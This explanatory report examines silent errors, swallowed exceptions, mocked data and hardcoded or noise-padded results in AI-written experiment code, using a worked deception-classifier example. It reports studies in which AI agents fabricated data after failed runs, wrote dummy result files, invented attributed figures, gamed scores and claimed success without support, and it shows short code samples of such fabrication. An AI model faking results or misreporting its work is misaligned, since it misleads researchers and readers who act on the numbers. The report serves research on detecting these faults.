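# Silent errors and shortcuts in machine learning experiment code written by AI

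## How experiment code produces a reported number

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers support most of their claims with experiments. They write code that trains a model on some data and tests it on other data, then report the resulting number in a table. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write much of this code, and some also run it. A *silent error* is a fault that invalidates the result without stopping the program or making the output look wrong. A *shortcut* is code that produces the required output or score without doing the assigned work. Both are easier to recognise after seeing what experiment code has to get right, which an invented experiment can show.

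### From the raw data to the table

Suppose a research group wants to catch chatbots that deceive their users. It has 10,000 transcripts of chatbot answers, each labeled by a human reader, and half of the transcripts are deceptive. The group trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to flag the deceptive ones. The classifier's true test accuracy is 70%, and the group would report that number if all its code were correct.

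The code begins by reading the transcripts from disk. It has to load the dataset that the paper names, read all of it, and keep each label matched to its transcript. The later steps do not check any of this, so training will still run if the code loads only 400 of 10,000 transcripts or shifts the labels down by one row.

Next the code divides the transcripts into three sets, each again half deceptive. The model learns from a training set of 8,000. The group uses a validation set of 1,000 to compare versions of the model and pick settings such as the length of training. It uses the last 1,000, the test set, for one measurement at the end. The code separates these sets because a model can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is a poor guide to its score on new ones. A group that tries fifty versions and keeps whichever does best on some set has also fitted that set, though more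 weakly. So the test score measures accuracy on new transcripts only if no test transcript, or near copy of one, appeared in an earlier step, and only if nobody used test scores to make choices. *Leakage* is any route by which information about the evaluation data reaches the model or the choice of method before evaluation. A *held-out set* is data that the researchers keep from the model until the final measurement and, where an AI agent runs the experiment, from the agent as well.

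Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until its answers on the training set mostly match the labels. The code has to train the same model that the paper describes, and later test the same version that it saved.

Scoring looks like the simplest step. The code runs the classifier on the n = 1,000 test transcripts and computes

accuracy = (number of predictions that match their labels) / n,

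which comes to 700/1,000. The standard error, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), is about 1.4 percentage points, so another sample of 1,000 transcripts would usually give something between 67% and 73%. The number also needs a *baseline*, the score of a simpler method on the same test set. Flagging every single transcript already gets 50% here.

Accuracy also depends on how the code extracts the model's answers, and when a model replies in sentences, this can affect the score more than the choice of model. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (Cao, Gang and Veluri, 2026) audited a suite of financial tasks for language models. Two rules for extracting answers from the same outputs gave accuracies up to 42 percentage points apart, and no leaderboard specified which rule produced its scores. On one task, nine of 34 published scores matched, to four decimal places, the score the code returns when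 no output is exactly the word "Yes".

The code then writes the score to a log, together with the settings and the seed, which is the number that starts the program's random-number generator. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the model's initial weights, so a new seed gives a slightly different model. Careful groups therefore train several times. Five seeds might give 69.1, 70.6, 70.2, 69.5 and 70.6, and the paper then reports the mean, 70.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The mean is a fair summary if it covers every run the group started and if the five runs used five different seeds. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in training, but it doesn't correct a fault in the code, because all five runs share it.

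Finally, somebody copies 70.0 into the table cell for this classifier's test accuracy. The recorded path from that cell back to the run that produced the number is its *provenance*, which is often less reliable than it looks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that experiment-tracking software logs whatever the code sends it. The software doesn't compare that record with the paper or confirm that the score came from the stated split. According to the survey, a bare accuracy of 0.91 is correct only relative to a split, a seed, a preprocessing chain and a definition of the metric.

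### Loud and silent failures

Experiment code is usually written in Python. If the code has the wrong path to the transcripts, Python raises an exception, which is an error signal. Unless other code handles the exception, the program prints the line at fault and stops. This is a loud failure. The group loses ten minutes, and the table stays empty until somebody fixes the error.

Now suppose the path is right, but the predictions sit in a column of 1,000 rows while the labels sit in a flat list of 1,000. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, does not object when the code compares the two. It stretches both into a 1,000 by 1,000 grid and compares every prediction with every label. Let p be the share of transcripts that the classifier flags. Half the labels are "deceptive", so the share of matches in the grid is

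p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½,

whatever p is. The code reports 50.0% for a classifier whose accuracy is 70%, and it would report 50.0% for a perfect one. The group would probably conclude that deception leaves no mark in the text, and move on.

Silent errors often seem to arise in the routine code around the model, though the evidence comes from two small samples. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking PyTorch models before training, sorts 28 cases from an existing collection of reproduced bugs. Thirteen raise an exception, six are questions more than bugs, and nine are silent. Six of the silent bugs lie outside the model itself, including an accuracy computed over mismatched shapes and a script that shuffles inputs and labels independently. In a second collection, a tool that inspects only the model could not catch 15 of 18 silent training errors. People often use AI to write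 this routine code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 researchers' accounts, collected in 2025, of a task they had used an AI tool for, and data handling was the most common.

Programmers fix the errors they can see, so the errors left in a finished program are mostly ones they can't. *FailureAtlas* (2026) makes this argument about the software that serves language models to users, where engineers had promptly investigated and patched or mitigated the visible faults in its catalogue. The catalogue has only five entries, so the argument rests more on its reasoning than on the count. Silent errors also lack a general test. A crash is a sign of failure in any program, but as *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains, an output is wrong only relative to what that specific code should have returned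 for that specific input.

In research, a plausible wrong number is worse than no number because people act on it. If a silent error turned the classifier's 70% accuracy into a reported 85%, a company that installed it would expect 15 errors in every hundred answers and get 30. Other research groups might also abandon a method with a correctly measured accuracy of 75%. O'Brien and colleagues note that coding errors have already forced retractions in healthcare and public policy. They add that scientists often write code to explore data or simulate systems that cannot be observed directly, so the scientists do not know beforehand what the right answer looks like.

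Running the work again is a limited safeguard, because an answer that comes out the same five times can still be wrong. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), AI coding agents attempted 50 bug-fixing tasks five times each. On 33 of the tasks, Llama 4 submitted a patch every time and none of the five worked. The same happened on 19 tasks for GPT-5 and 4 for Gemini. Newer models have very likely improved on this.

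*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) warns that scientists may trust AI-written code so little that they fail to submit accurate work, and calls this arguably worse than submitting inaccurate work. That ranking is hard to accept in general, because a group can publish a withheld result later, while somebody has to discover a wrong one before anyone can withdraw it. Still, the warning is a fair reason not to treat every unexplained number as false.

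### What to call a wrong number

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the work described in the paper was done and, if the code departed from that description, whether the reader is told.

| Kind | Did the described work happen? | Does the reader learn of the departure? | In the classifier experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Yes, with a fault in it | No, because nobody noticed it | The code compares every prediction with every label, and the paper reports 50% |
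| Shortcut | Not as the task required | Sometimes | The code trains on 500 of the 8,000 transcripts to finish sooner |
| Reward hacking | No; the score rises without it | Sometimes | The code reads the test labels and returns them as predictions |
| Fabrication | No | No | The paper reports 85%, and no run on the transcripts produced that number |
| Misattribution | Yes, but it gave a different number | No | The paper reports 78% as test accuracy; 78% is the score on the training set |

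The kinds overlap. Reward hacking is a shortcut that raises the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement, and any shortcut can end in fabrication if somebody reports its output as the real result. The distinction between fabrication and misattribution matters because searching the experiment's files for a misattributed number won't reveal the error, since the number is there but belongs to something else. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled numbers in papers by AI agents and classified roughly four in five of the unsupported ones as misattributed.

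If a group cannot get the transcripts and has a program generate 10,000 artificial ones, a paper that calls them artificial still describes the work accurately. Using them may be a shortcut, if the assignment was to use real transcripts, and they support a weaker claim, but readers can take that into account. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) observed this pattern in papers by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which often framed its work as a pilot or feasibility study. These papers had less fabrication but also less evidence. The disclosure has to be in the paper, because someone who reads only the results table won't see a code comment such as "synthetic data for now". Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that two systems for automated research occasionally generated their own datasets and did not say so in their papers.

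A dummy file is harder to classify. Programmers routinely invent a few rows of data to check that their code loads, and a leftover dummy file is harmless if the final run reads the real one. If the final run reads the dummy by accident, the reported number did not come from the transcripts, which is as bad for the reader as an invented number. It is still a mistake, because nobody knew there was anything to disclose. It is fabrication if the agent wrote the dummy because the real file would not open, then reported the score as real. The finished code may look identical in both cases. The *trace*, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions, commands and outputs during a run, can distinguish them. Where no trace survives, the safest word is "unsupported". Alfaqeeh and colleagues follow a similar rule: their annotators marked a number "not found" if no available file supported it, and did not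 count this as fabrication, because the agent might have computed the number and never saved it.

This report treats a wrong metric formula, such as one that divides by the wrong total, as a mistake rather than fabrication, because the data were real and the model ran. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) counts any mismatch between a paper and its code or results as fabrication. Under this definition, faulty formulas make up 24.0% of its "experiment fabrication" cases and plain bugs another 3.5%.

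Agents sometimes disclose their own exploits. *Infinity Machine* (2026), on a self-improving research agent, reports four incidents in which agents gamed a score. In two of them, the agents had described the exploit in their notes or final message before the human operator found it in the scores. These two incidents are not fabrication, since the agents disclosed the exploit, but they are still reward hacking because disclosure does not make the score any more valid.

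### Who sees the code

Whether anyone can notice a silent error depends on AI's role in the work. In the most familiar arrangement, a person asks a coding assistant for code, looks it over and runs it. That person can see every line, but the researchers surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues mentioned reading the code in only 19.4% of their accounts. They mentioned running it in 52.8%, which in the survey means starting the code and checking that it finishes without errors. By itself, that catches only loud failures. They mentioned a test suite in 2.8% of accounts and a colleague's review in 2.0%. Each account is a recollection of a single episode, and people surely left things out. The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the kind of checking they reported.

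A *research agent* is a language model that plans, writes and runs experiments through tools, with or without a person in the loop. Often it carries out a person's plan. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) distinguishes close supervision, where the person reviews each output and assigns the next task, from looser supervision, where the agent works through a whole research plan and the person steers and audits from time to time. The paper's longest session ran for over 20 hours without human intervention. After a session that long, the person will probably read the agent's report first and only some of the code, if any. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes the human role as moving towards specifying the task, its evaluators and the rubrics that work must meet to pass each stage, which means the person's own errors can affect more of the work. *Bridging the Gap on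 AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) found that an agent working from a published description of a model tends to reproduce the errors in that description.

The most automated systems take a topic and return a finished paper. The AI Scientist, an early example, and its successor The AI Scientist-v2 can do this with no human step in between. By contrast, Luo and colleagues report that the developers of Carl and Zochi require a human expert to verify the output after the idea stage, after the experiments and after the writing. A paper by The AI Scientist-v2 has passed peer review at a workshop, after which the system's developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. It is possible that no human has read the code behind such papers, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the people who act on an agent's report often never see the code, the logs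 or the intermediate files. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or traces an outsider would need to work out which run, if any, produced a given number.

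## Swallowed exceptions and silent fallback values

When a line in a Python `try` block raises an exception, Python runs the `except` block beneath it and carries on instead of stopping the program. It prints no warning unless the programmer has written code to print one. A *swallowed exception* is a runtime error that the code catches and ignores, or replaces with a default value. The loop below scores the deception classifier on its test set and swallows any exception raised while processing a transcript.

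```python
correct = total = 0
for text, label in test_set:
    try:
        prediction = classify(parse(text))
    except Exception:
        continue
    correct += (prediction == label)
    total += 1
print(correct / total)
```

Here `parse` converts the raw transcript into the form that the classifier expects, and `continue` moves on to the next transcript. A transcript that fails to parse adds nothing to `correct` or `total`, so the program prints the accuracy over only the remaining transcripts.

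Small changes to the code produce the other common versions of this error. If `prediction = "deceptive"` replaces `continue`, every failed transcript gets a default answer and the total is still 1,000. If the code works in batches of 50 and skips any batch that raises an exception, ten bad transcripts in ten different batches also remove 490 good ones. Transcripts can also be lost later in the code, when the parser returns a blank for each one it cannot read and a line such as `table.dropna()` deletes every row that contains a blank. Even without that line, pandas, the usual Python library for tables, leaves out blanks when it computes a mean.

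`except Exception` is broad enough to catch a misspelled function name, whereas `except UnicodeDecodeError` would catch only text in an unreadable encoding. In the version with the default answer, if `classify` is misspelled, the classifier never runs, all 1,000 transcripts count as "deceptive", and the program prints 0.5. The same typo has a better outcome in the skipping version, where `total` stays at zero and the division crashes.

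### The arithmetic of 200 hard transcripts

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 test transcripts fail to parse because they are long and full of nested quotations. Of these 200 transcripts, 150 are deceptive. They are also hard to judge, and the classifier would get only 80 of them right with a working parser. It gets 620 of the other 800 right, so its true accuracy is 70%.

| What the code does with the 200 | Counted as right | Divided by | Reported accuracy |
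|---|---|---|---|
| Parses them correctly | 700 | 1,000 | 70.0% |
| Skips them | 620 | 800 | 77.5% |
| Labels them all "deceptive" | 770 | 1,000 | 77.0% |
| Labels them all "honest" | 670 | 1,000 | 67.0% |
| Counts them all as wrong | 620 | 1,000 | 62.0% |

A single formula covers every row. Let f be the share of items that fail, a the classifier's real accuracy on those items, and r the accuracy that the code in effect credits them with. Then

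reported accuracy − true accuracy = f × (r − a).

If the code gives failed items a default label, r is the share of those items for which that label happens to be correct, here 150/200, so the error is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.40), or 7 points. If the code skips failed items, r is the accuracy on all the other items, 77.5%, so the error is 0.2 × (0.775 − 0.40), or 7.5 points.

Skipping would therefore do little harm if the parser failed at random. The classifier would be about as accurate on the skipped transcripts as on the rest, so r − a would be close to zero, and the only effect would be a slightly larger standard error, 1.6 points instead of 1.4. But parsers rarely fail at random. Length, odd formatting and mixed languages can each break a parser and also make a transcript harder to classify. Assigning a default label distorts the score even when failures are random. With a 70% accurate classifier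 and evenly split labels, 200 random failures labelled "deceptive" would lower the reported accuracy to about 66%.

Error bars and repeated runs would not reveal this error. The skipping version's 77.5% is more than five standard errors above the true 70%, and new seeds would not change which transcripts fail. The error also distorts comparisons with other methods. A classifier that reads every transcript and correctly scores 75% would appear worse than the skipping version, although it is five points better. Skipping also lowers the baseline of flagging every transcript from 50% to about 44% (350/800).

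If a group knows about the parsing failures and reports 620 correct out of 800 scored items, with 200 unparsed, readers can work out that accuracy on the full set is between 62% and 82%. That range is too wide for most purposes, so the group has a good reason to fix the parser. Counting the scored items would reveal failures that the code skipped, but not those it gave a default label, because they still count toward the total of 1,000.

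### Why services use fallbacks

In a service, a fallback is often good engineering. If an online shop's recommendation model times out, a list of bestsellers is better than an error page, and the engineers can count the timeouts separately. In an experiment, nobody is waiting for an answer about one transcript. The output is a single number that summarises all the transcripts, so a fallback answer becomes part of the measurement and a reader cannot remove it.

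Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stops when it cannot do its job properly, and fail-open if it continues. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a framework for auditing AI-generated code, gives a short example of fail-open code that conceals a failure. A function tries to save some data and returns the status "ok". If the save fails, it logs a warning and still returns "ok". Parris accepts that some code of this kind is intentional, and the warning would help an engineer who watches the log, but a later step of an experiment that reads only the status would not detect the failure.

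Swallowed errors cause trouble in services too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents silent failures in a production system that runs AI agents. The early failures were ordinary swallowed errors, but some repairs made the problem worse. One helper, written to retry failed commands, silently killed twenty scripts partway through. In another case, 67 checks had been executing empty strings, so they verified nothing.

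Research code sometimes needs to catch exceptions. A program that sends 1,000 transcripts to a model over the internet will probably lose its connection a few times, and retrying the failed requests does not bias the score. The handler should catch only the specific connection error and, if the retries run out, record which transcript failed. Even a handler that catches only one type of error can hide a serious failure. Suppose the code catches only `FileNotFoundError` when it loads the trained classifier, and creates a new, untrained one if the file is missing. The rest of the code runs normally, and the paper reports the untrained classifier's accuracy, near 50%, as the trained classifier's result.

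### How often AI-written code does this

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) reports the largest count, based on running automated code checkers on 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) by AI coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories. Broad exception handling was the most frequent problem the assistants introduced, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all the issues in Python code. In one case, Claude Code put the code that loaded a data file in a `try` block, with only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing, under `except`, and a fix followed within hours.

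The problem is less severe than these figures make it seem. About nine in ten commits introduced no detectable issue, and the checkers flag a broad handler even when it is harmless. The assistants also removed slightly more code smells, the general class that includes broad handlers, than they added. Liu and colleagues had no human-written code for comparison.

Parris compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 written by people, matched on language and size. The scanner found 263 exception-handling failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones, a ratio of 1.4. An earlier sample of 300 files on each side gave almost exactly the same ratio, with 61 and 43 failures. Scattered fallback logic was about equally common in both groups, at 33 cases in the AI files and 35 in the human ones, so the excess lies in swallowed errors more than in fallbacks generally. Parris suspects that training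 penalises a crash more than a wrong output, and built the scanner to look for this pattern. The matching also did not account for what the software is for. The direction of the result is believable, but the ratio comes from one author's scanner and is not a precise estimate.

Tests seldom run exception handlers. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) found that in agents' accepted Python code changes, 81.0% of the added lines in error-handling blocks never ran in any test, compared with 63.1% of lines that simply assign a value. So a fallback may well run for the first time during the real experiment. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that models writing Java commonly raised a generic exception instead of a specific one. Code that handles a generic exception must catch nearly everything, so this can also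 make narrow handlers harder to write.

All of these counts come from general software, and the rates may not carry over to research code. There appears to be no study of similar size that counts swallowed exceptions in research code, whether written by agents or by people. Research agents do encounter many errors that could lead them to add a fallback. In *EXP-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents can carry out AI research experiments, faulty environments or missing libraries accounted for 29.38% of failures at the execution stage. Script errors, such as a missing file of saved model weights, accounted for 23.84%. Current agents surely fail less often than those of early 2025, but they also run far more experiments.

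Some systems respond to crashes automatically. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research agent with a repair loop that records how an experiment failed, or that its results were degenerate, and generates a fix. This saves a lot of work, and most fixes may be sound. But the loop can patch a crash before anyone sees it, and one of the easiest patches is to wrap the failing line in a `try` block.

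*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 issues that users had filed about AI coding tools. Agents that could not complete a task often suppressed errors, altered the environment or claimed success without support, when they should have stopped. More than 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration, which is the work an agent does after an experiment crashes. Users file issues when something has gone wrong, so these reports show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

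### When the honest answer is to stop

In a guest article for IEEE Spectrum in January 2026, Jamie Twiss described asking several versions of ChatGPT to repair a program that refers to a column missing from its table. No edit to the program can supply the missing data. According to a summary of the article, hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), older versions tended to point out the missing column or add defensive checks. Twiss complains that newer assistants have moved towards code that runs cleanly but is subtly wrong. Such a repair might replace the missing values with row numbers, giving the user a full column of meaningless numbers.

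Twiss's impossible request is a good test question but weak evidence of a trend, because it is one small test on a few models that are now out of date. Twiss also argued that the core models had stopped improving in 2025 and then begun to get worse. A single task could not establish that, and the models released since have been much stronger. The defensive checks that Twiss credits to older versions also need a closer look, because a check that fills the column with a default value instead of usefully stopping the program is another swallowed error.

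*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, November 2026) is a more controlled experiment on whether an agent's response to a failed action depends on where the error message appears in its conversation. In one part, a coding agent worked on six small tasks, each of which required it to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check the file with tests. In one condition, the service refused every request because the agent lacked an access token. The agent should then have told the user, and any result file it wrote could only contain invented results.

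When the error appeared only in the tool's output, as is normal, Qwen3-8B wrote an invented file in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six. The same models did so in 17% to 33% of runs on two other widely used programs for running language models. The researchers then had their software repeat the error in a new user message and instruct the agent to tell the user what had happened. In all 12 runs with this change, the agent reported the problem after a single request and wrote no result file.

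The instruction probably explains part of that improvement, since it told the agent what to do. Simpler tests in the same paper separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of where the error appears. With identical instructions, moving the error from the tool's output to a user message improved the next action in four of six models and made none significantly worse. When the software had deleted the failed request from the conversation, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool in all 60 cases despite an explicit order not to. A new user message placed after the failed request made it stop in 59 of 60.

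Reading the final messages also showed that reporting the error does not guarantee reliable results. Under normal delivery, an automatic keyword search counted seven of the 12 runs as having reported the access problem. Two of those seven had still left an invented result file, and another claimed that the tests had passed. An invented file would fail the tests because they computed their expected values from the real data, but research groups rarely have such tests.

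These percentages come from one agent on six tasks, using models far smaller than the leading ones, so they are weak evidence of how often a current research agent would invent a file. The remedy also doesn't cover missing files or commands that exit with an error, which are among the most common failures in machine learning experiments. The software added no instruction for them because the right response depends on the circumstances.

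## Mocked data and hardcoded results

The agents that Woo and colleagues tested sometimes invented a whole result file. An agent can also invent just one part of a machine learning experiment and write genuine code for the rest. Three versions of the deception experiment show which parts an agent can invent.

```python
# Version A: invented input
texts, labels = make_fake_transcripts(10_000)

# Version B: simulated component
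def classify(text, label):
    return label if random.random() < 0.85 else 1 - label

# Version C: typed-in output
accuracy = 0.85
```

Version A uses *mocked data*, which is invented or generated data put in place of the real data the experiment is said to use. The code after that line really does train a classifier, keep the test set separate and count the correct answers, but the accuracy depends on the rule that generated the transcripts. Suppose the rule gives each fake transcript an "evasiveness" score, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +d for deceptive transcripts and −d for honest ones. The best possible classifier flags every score above zero. Its accuracy is Φ(d), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d, which is 69% for d = 0.5, 84% for d = 1 and 93% for d = 1.5. The choice of d therefore determines the result, and whoever makes it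 may not notice, because d looks like a minor setting.

Version B keeps the real transcripts and labels but replaces the classifier with a stand-in that receives the correct label and returns it 85% of the time, without using the text. The scoring code then correctly scores 1,000 predictions and prints about 85%. An agent can replace other components in the same way, such as a language model that grades answers, a human rater or a robot's environment. Of the three versions, this one may be the hardest to spot in a long program, because the data are real and the scoring is correct.

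Version C is the simplest form of a *hardcoded result*, a reported value that is typed into the code, or randomly sampled around a typed-in number, instead of measured.

All three have honest uses. Unit tests, small programs that each check one function, need invented inputs with known answers. If three of four made-up predictions are right, the accuracy function should return 0.75. The faulty comparison in the first section, which checked every prediction against every label, would return 0.5 if there were two labels of each kind, and the test would fail. A stand-in classifier that always answers "deceptive" lets a programmer check the logging without paying for thousands of model calls, and the program should print exactly 50%. Typed-in numbers can be settings, expected answers in a test, or another group's published score quoted with its source.

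Simulation is also a legitimate research method. A statistician may generate data with a known effect to test whether a new method recovers it, and engineers often train robots in simulators before using real ones. Simulation becomes a problem when a paper presents its output as a measurement of something real.

A single invented value can invalidate a result. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose request for past weather data failed because its access key did not cover them. A search also returned no temperatures. The agent then made up three temperatures, attributed them to the official records of the Japan Meteorological Agency, and used one of them, 23.4°C, in its calculation. The false attribution makes the error worse because readers have less reason to check a figure credited to a national weather service.

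### Two conference submissions

In *FABSCORE*, Chen and colleagues checked AI-written papers against their code. They describe two submissions to the 2025 Agents4Science conference, which took papers with an AI system as the primary author but allowed people to help.

Submission 307 proposed a way to find anomalies in networks that change over time. In a section on real datasets, it reported a relative improvement of 15–30% over existing models in F1 score, which is lowered by missed anomalies and false alarms. The accompanying code stored F1 scores in a list, including 0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65, next to the comment "Our Method". It contained no comparison with the existing models on any real dataset, and another comment read "For demonstration, creating synthetic data".

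That second comment is accurate, but the paper did not include this warning. An agent may have written the list to try out a chart that was later presented as a finding. It is equally possible that the agent never intended to run the comparison. Only a trace could show which happened.

Submission 220 reported that a method called BiCA had a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defined as the fraction of episodes (attempts at a task) that reached the goal within a limited number of steps. The evaluation script set a base success rate of 0.85 and produced the reported values with `np.random.normal()`, which draws random numbers from a bell curve, instead of computing that fraction.

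*FABSCORE* classifies submission 307 as data fabrication, even though its scores were typed in, because it records the earliest fault in the experiment when a claim has several. It classifies submission 220 as experiment fabrication. Mocked data account for 64.6% of the 99 data fabrication claims, and simulated or hardcoded values account for 44.6% of the 1,174 experiment fabrication claims. Together these make up roughly 590 claims, or 40% of all those Chen and colleagues counted as fabrication. A language model sorted the claims by cause. The share of papers affected could be quite different, because a single hardcoded script can invalidate every cell of a large table.

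### Why the noise looks like measurement

Most reviewers would question a paper that reported exactly 85% for every run, because real scores are seldom round numbers and repeated training runs seldom give identical results. Adding noise to a hardcoded score hides both signs, and in the deception experiment this takes only two lines of code.

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
accuracy = rng.normal(0.85, 0.007)
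```

Five seeds might give 84.6, 85.9, 85.1, 84.4 and 85.7, which the paper would report as 85.1% with a standard deviation of 0.7. The real classifier scored 70.0% with the same standard deviation, so readers couldn't tell from the error bar that the program that produced the 85.1% never opened a transcript.

The arithmetic explains why more runs do not help. Let c be the typed-in centre, s the typed-in spread and n the number of runs. The reported mean is

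mean = c + (s / √n) × z,

where z is a random number from a standard bell curve, and the reported standard deviation is an estimate of s. Both table entries therefore estimate numbers that were already in the code. With a hundred seeds instead of five, the mean would simply settle closer to 85%.

Statistical tests also fail to detect invented results. If a rival method really scores 75%, the invented advantage is about 10 percentage points, and the standard error of the invented mean is 0.7/√5, or about 0.3 points. The gap is more than 30 standard errors, which would be overwhelmingly significant under any test. Significance tests assess whether chance could explain a difference between measurements, and they assume that the measurements were actually made.

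Anyone who runs the script with the first seed gets the same 84.6%, so a reviewer who reruns the code would find that the results match the paper's table. Reading the two lines would expose the problem, but a research agent's code may run to thousands of lines, and these two could be in a helper file with an ordinary name.

In submission 220, the ± 4.5 presumably reflects the width of the noise in the script, but readers would normally take it as a sign of how consistently the method works. An invented error bar is therefore worse than none, because without one a careful reader would have asked how much the results vary.

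### From a failed run to a finished file

Readers can rarely tell from finished code how made-up results got there. The best description of how it happens comes from a physics benchmark. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng et al., 2026) gave coding agents 30 published papers from 11 subfields of physics and asked them to reproduce the numerical results. Each agent received a paper and instructions, wrote the code from scratch and saved its results in data files of a specified format. Physicists had already reproduced every paper, so the graders could compare the agents' results with reference data.

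In several tasks, the agents followed the same three steps:

1. The agent wrote plausible simulation code, which then crashed, failed to converge on an answer or ran too slowly.
2. Instead of finding the cause, the agent filled the output files by another route, with a simplified formula, typed-in values or a curve fitted by hand.
3. The files met the format requirements, so they looked like finished work.

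One of these tasks involved the density matrix renormalization group, a method for calculating the properties of many interacting quantum particles. The method first builds an approximate solution, then sweeps back and forth through the system to improve it. The agent's program had code for both stages, but the second stage only repeated the first. The scripts that produced the figures did not use the simulation's results and instead computed exponential decay curves from hardcoded constants. The values in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

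A program like this is difficult to review because it contains the right stages under the right names. A reviewer would have to trace the data from the simulation to the figure to discover that none of the simulation's output is plotted. The scores in *PRBench* show a similar gap. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.3-Codex model, scored 92% for following the instructions but 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers.

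Invented data need not account for most of that gap, because the agents also made many honest errors that gave no warning. In one task, an agent left out a step that reorders data before an inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into a signal over time. The omission moved a light pulse by 500 femtoseconds, out of the time window that the agent had to report, and left a file of values close to zero. A very low accuracy score can therefore come from invented data or an honest error, and somebody has to read the code to tell which. Qiu and colleagues did not publish an overall count of the invented files, so their work is better evidence of how agents invent data than of how often they do it.

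The agents had explicit instructions not to hardcode outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an agent becomes less likely to follow such a rule over a long session of writing, debugging and rewriting code. That would fit Woo and colleagues' finding that a fresh user message after a failure changes what an agent does next. However, *PRBench* did not test this idea, which could be done by, for example, repeating the rule late in the session.

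Reference data also help reveal invented results. A physicist who has the correct decay curve can see that a reported one is wrong by a factor of a thousand. In new research, nobody has the correct curve, and an agent that knows the field will probably invent a curve with roughly the expected shape.

In one machine learning case in *EXP-Bench* (May 2025), the fabrication was outside the main program. The task concerned HEAL, a system that lets vehicles combine their sensor data to detect objects. It tested whether detection would remain accurate if each vehicle's estimates of its own position and direction were off by up to 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to rebuild the original evaluation script, which the benchmark had removed.

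The rebuilt evaluation script had the same purpose as the original and a similar structure. But the agent also wrote a second script to run the whole experiment. It called the evaluation, then created dummy result files with fixed accuracy values for the different levels of error. A reviewer who compared only the evaluation script with the original would have seen a reasonable attempt. The benchmark's monitor, a language model that searches the agent's logs for fake or placeholder data, found the dummy files and failed the attempt.

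Running the code would have been a poor substitute for the monitor. *EXP-Bench* points out that a mock implementation can run without errors, so a check that only executes the code overrates it. A mock may even be more likely to pass than a real implementation, because it doesn't need to download a large dataset or load libraries that may be missing.

### Eight tasks out of ten

The best-known figure on invented results comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author as *FABSCORE*. It reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. The benchmark has 201 research tasks from workshops at three leading machine learning conferences, but the 80% figure comes from only ten of them, which the researchers chose by hand to keep the work manageable. Most of the ten were about making AI trustworthy.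 The researchers gave them to a single coding agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in eight of the ten, the reported results were based on synthesized or placeholder data.

The figure is imprecise because there were only ten tasks. If they were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%, and a hand-picked set would give even less basis for generalising. The result does show that the behaviour was common in this setup, and the researchers also investigated its cause.

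An AI judge with access to the code had flagged the cases, and the researchers then read the agent's execution traces. The agent often invented results after failing to run the experiment, for example because of a runtime error or a library that would not install. It did this even when its instructions told it not to fabricate results. Qiu and colleagues later saw the same sequence in physics, with different models and different kinds of task, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one agent.

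The tasks themselves may have made failure more likely. Language models had proposed the research ideas, and the agent had to carry them out on one server with four consumer graphics cards. In a related analysis of complete papers, Chen and colleagues suggest that some ideas were not feasible with the available resources and that the systems could not find this out beforehand or report it. A student can tell a supervisor that a project is impossible, but these systems moved on to a write-up stage that needed results.

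That related analysis covered two systems, the benchmark's own agent and The AI Scientist-v2, on the same ten tasks. Each produced faked experimental results on more than half of the tasks, and almost every paper from The AI Scientist-v2 contained faked results. Two language models searched for problems, and human annotators checked the evidence only for those the models had flagged. The annotators could therefore remove false alarms but were unlikely to find cases the models had missed.

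The human reviewers who scored the papers relied mostly on the text and common sense. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored close to 0.5. In the deception experiment, the equivalent would be random guessing reaching 65% accuracy on a test set where half the transcripts are deceptive. Such a slip can help reviewers spot invented results, but a more capable model would probably invent a baseline of 50%.

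### Newer agents

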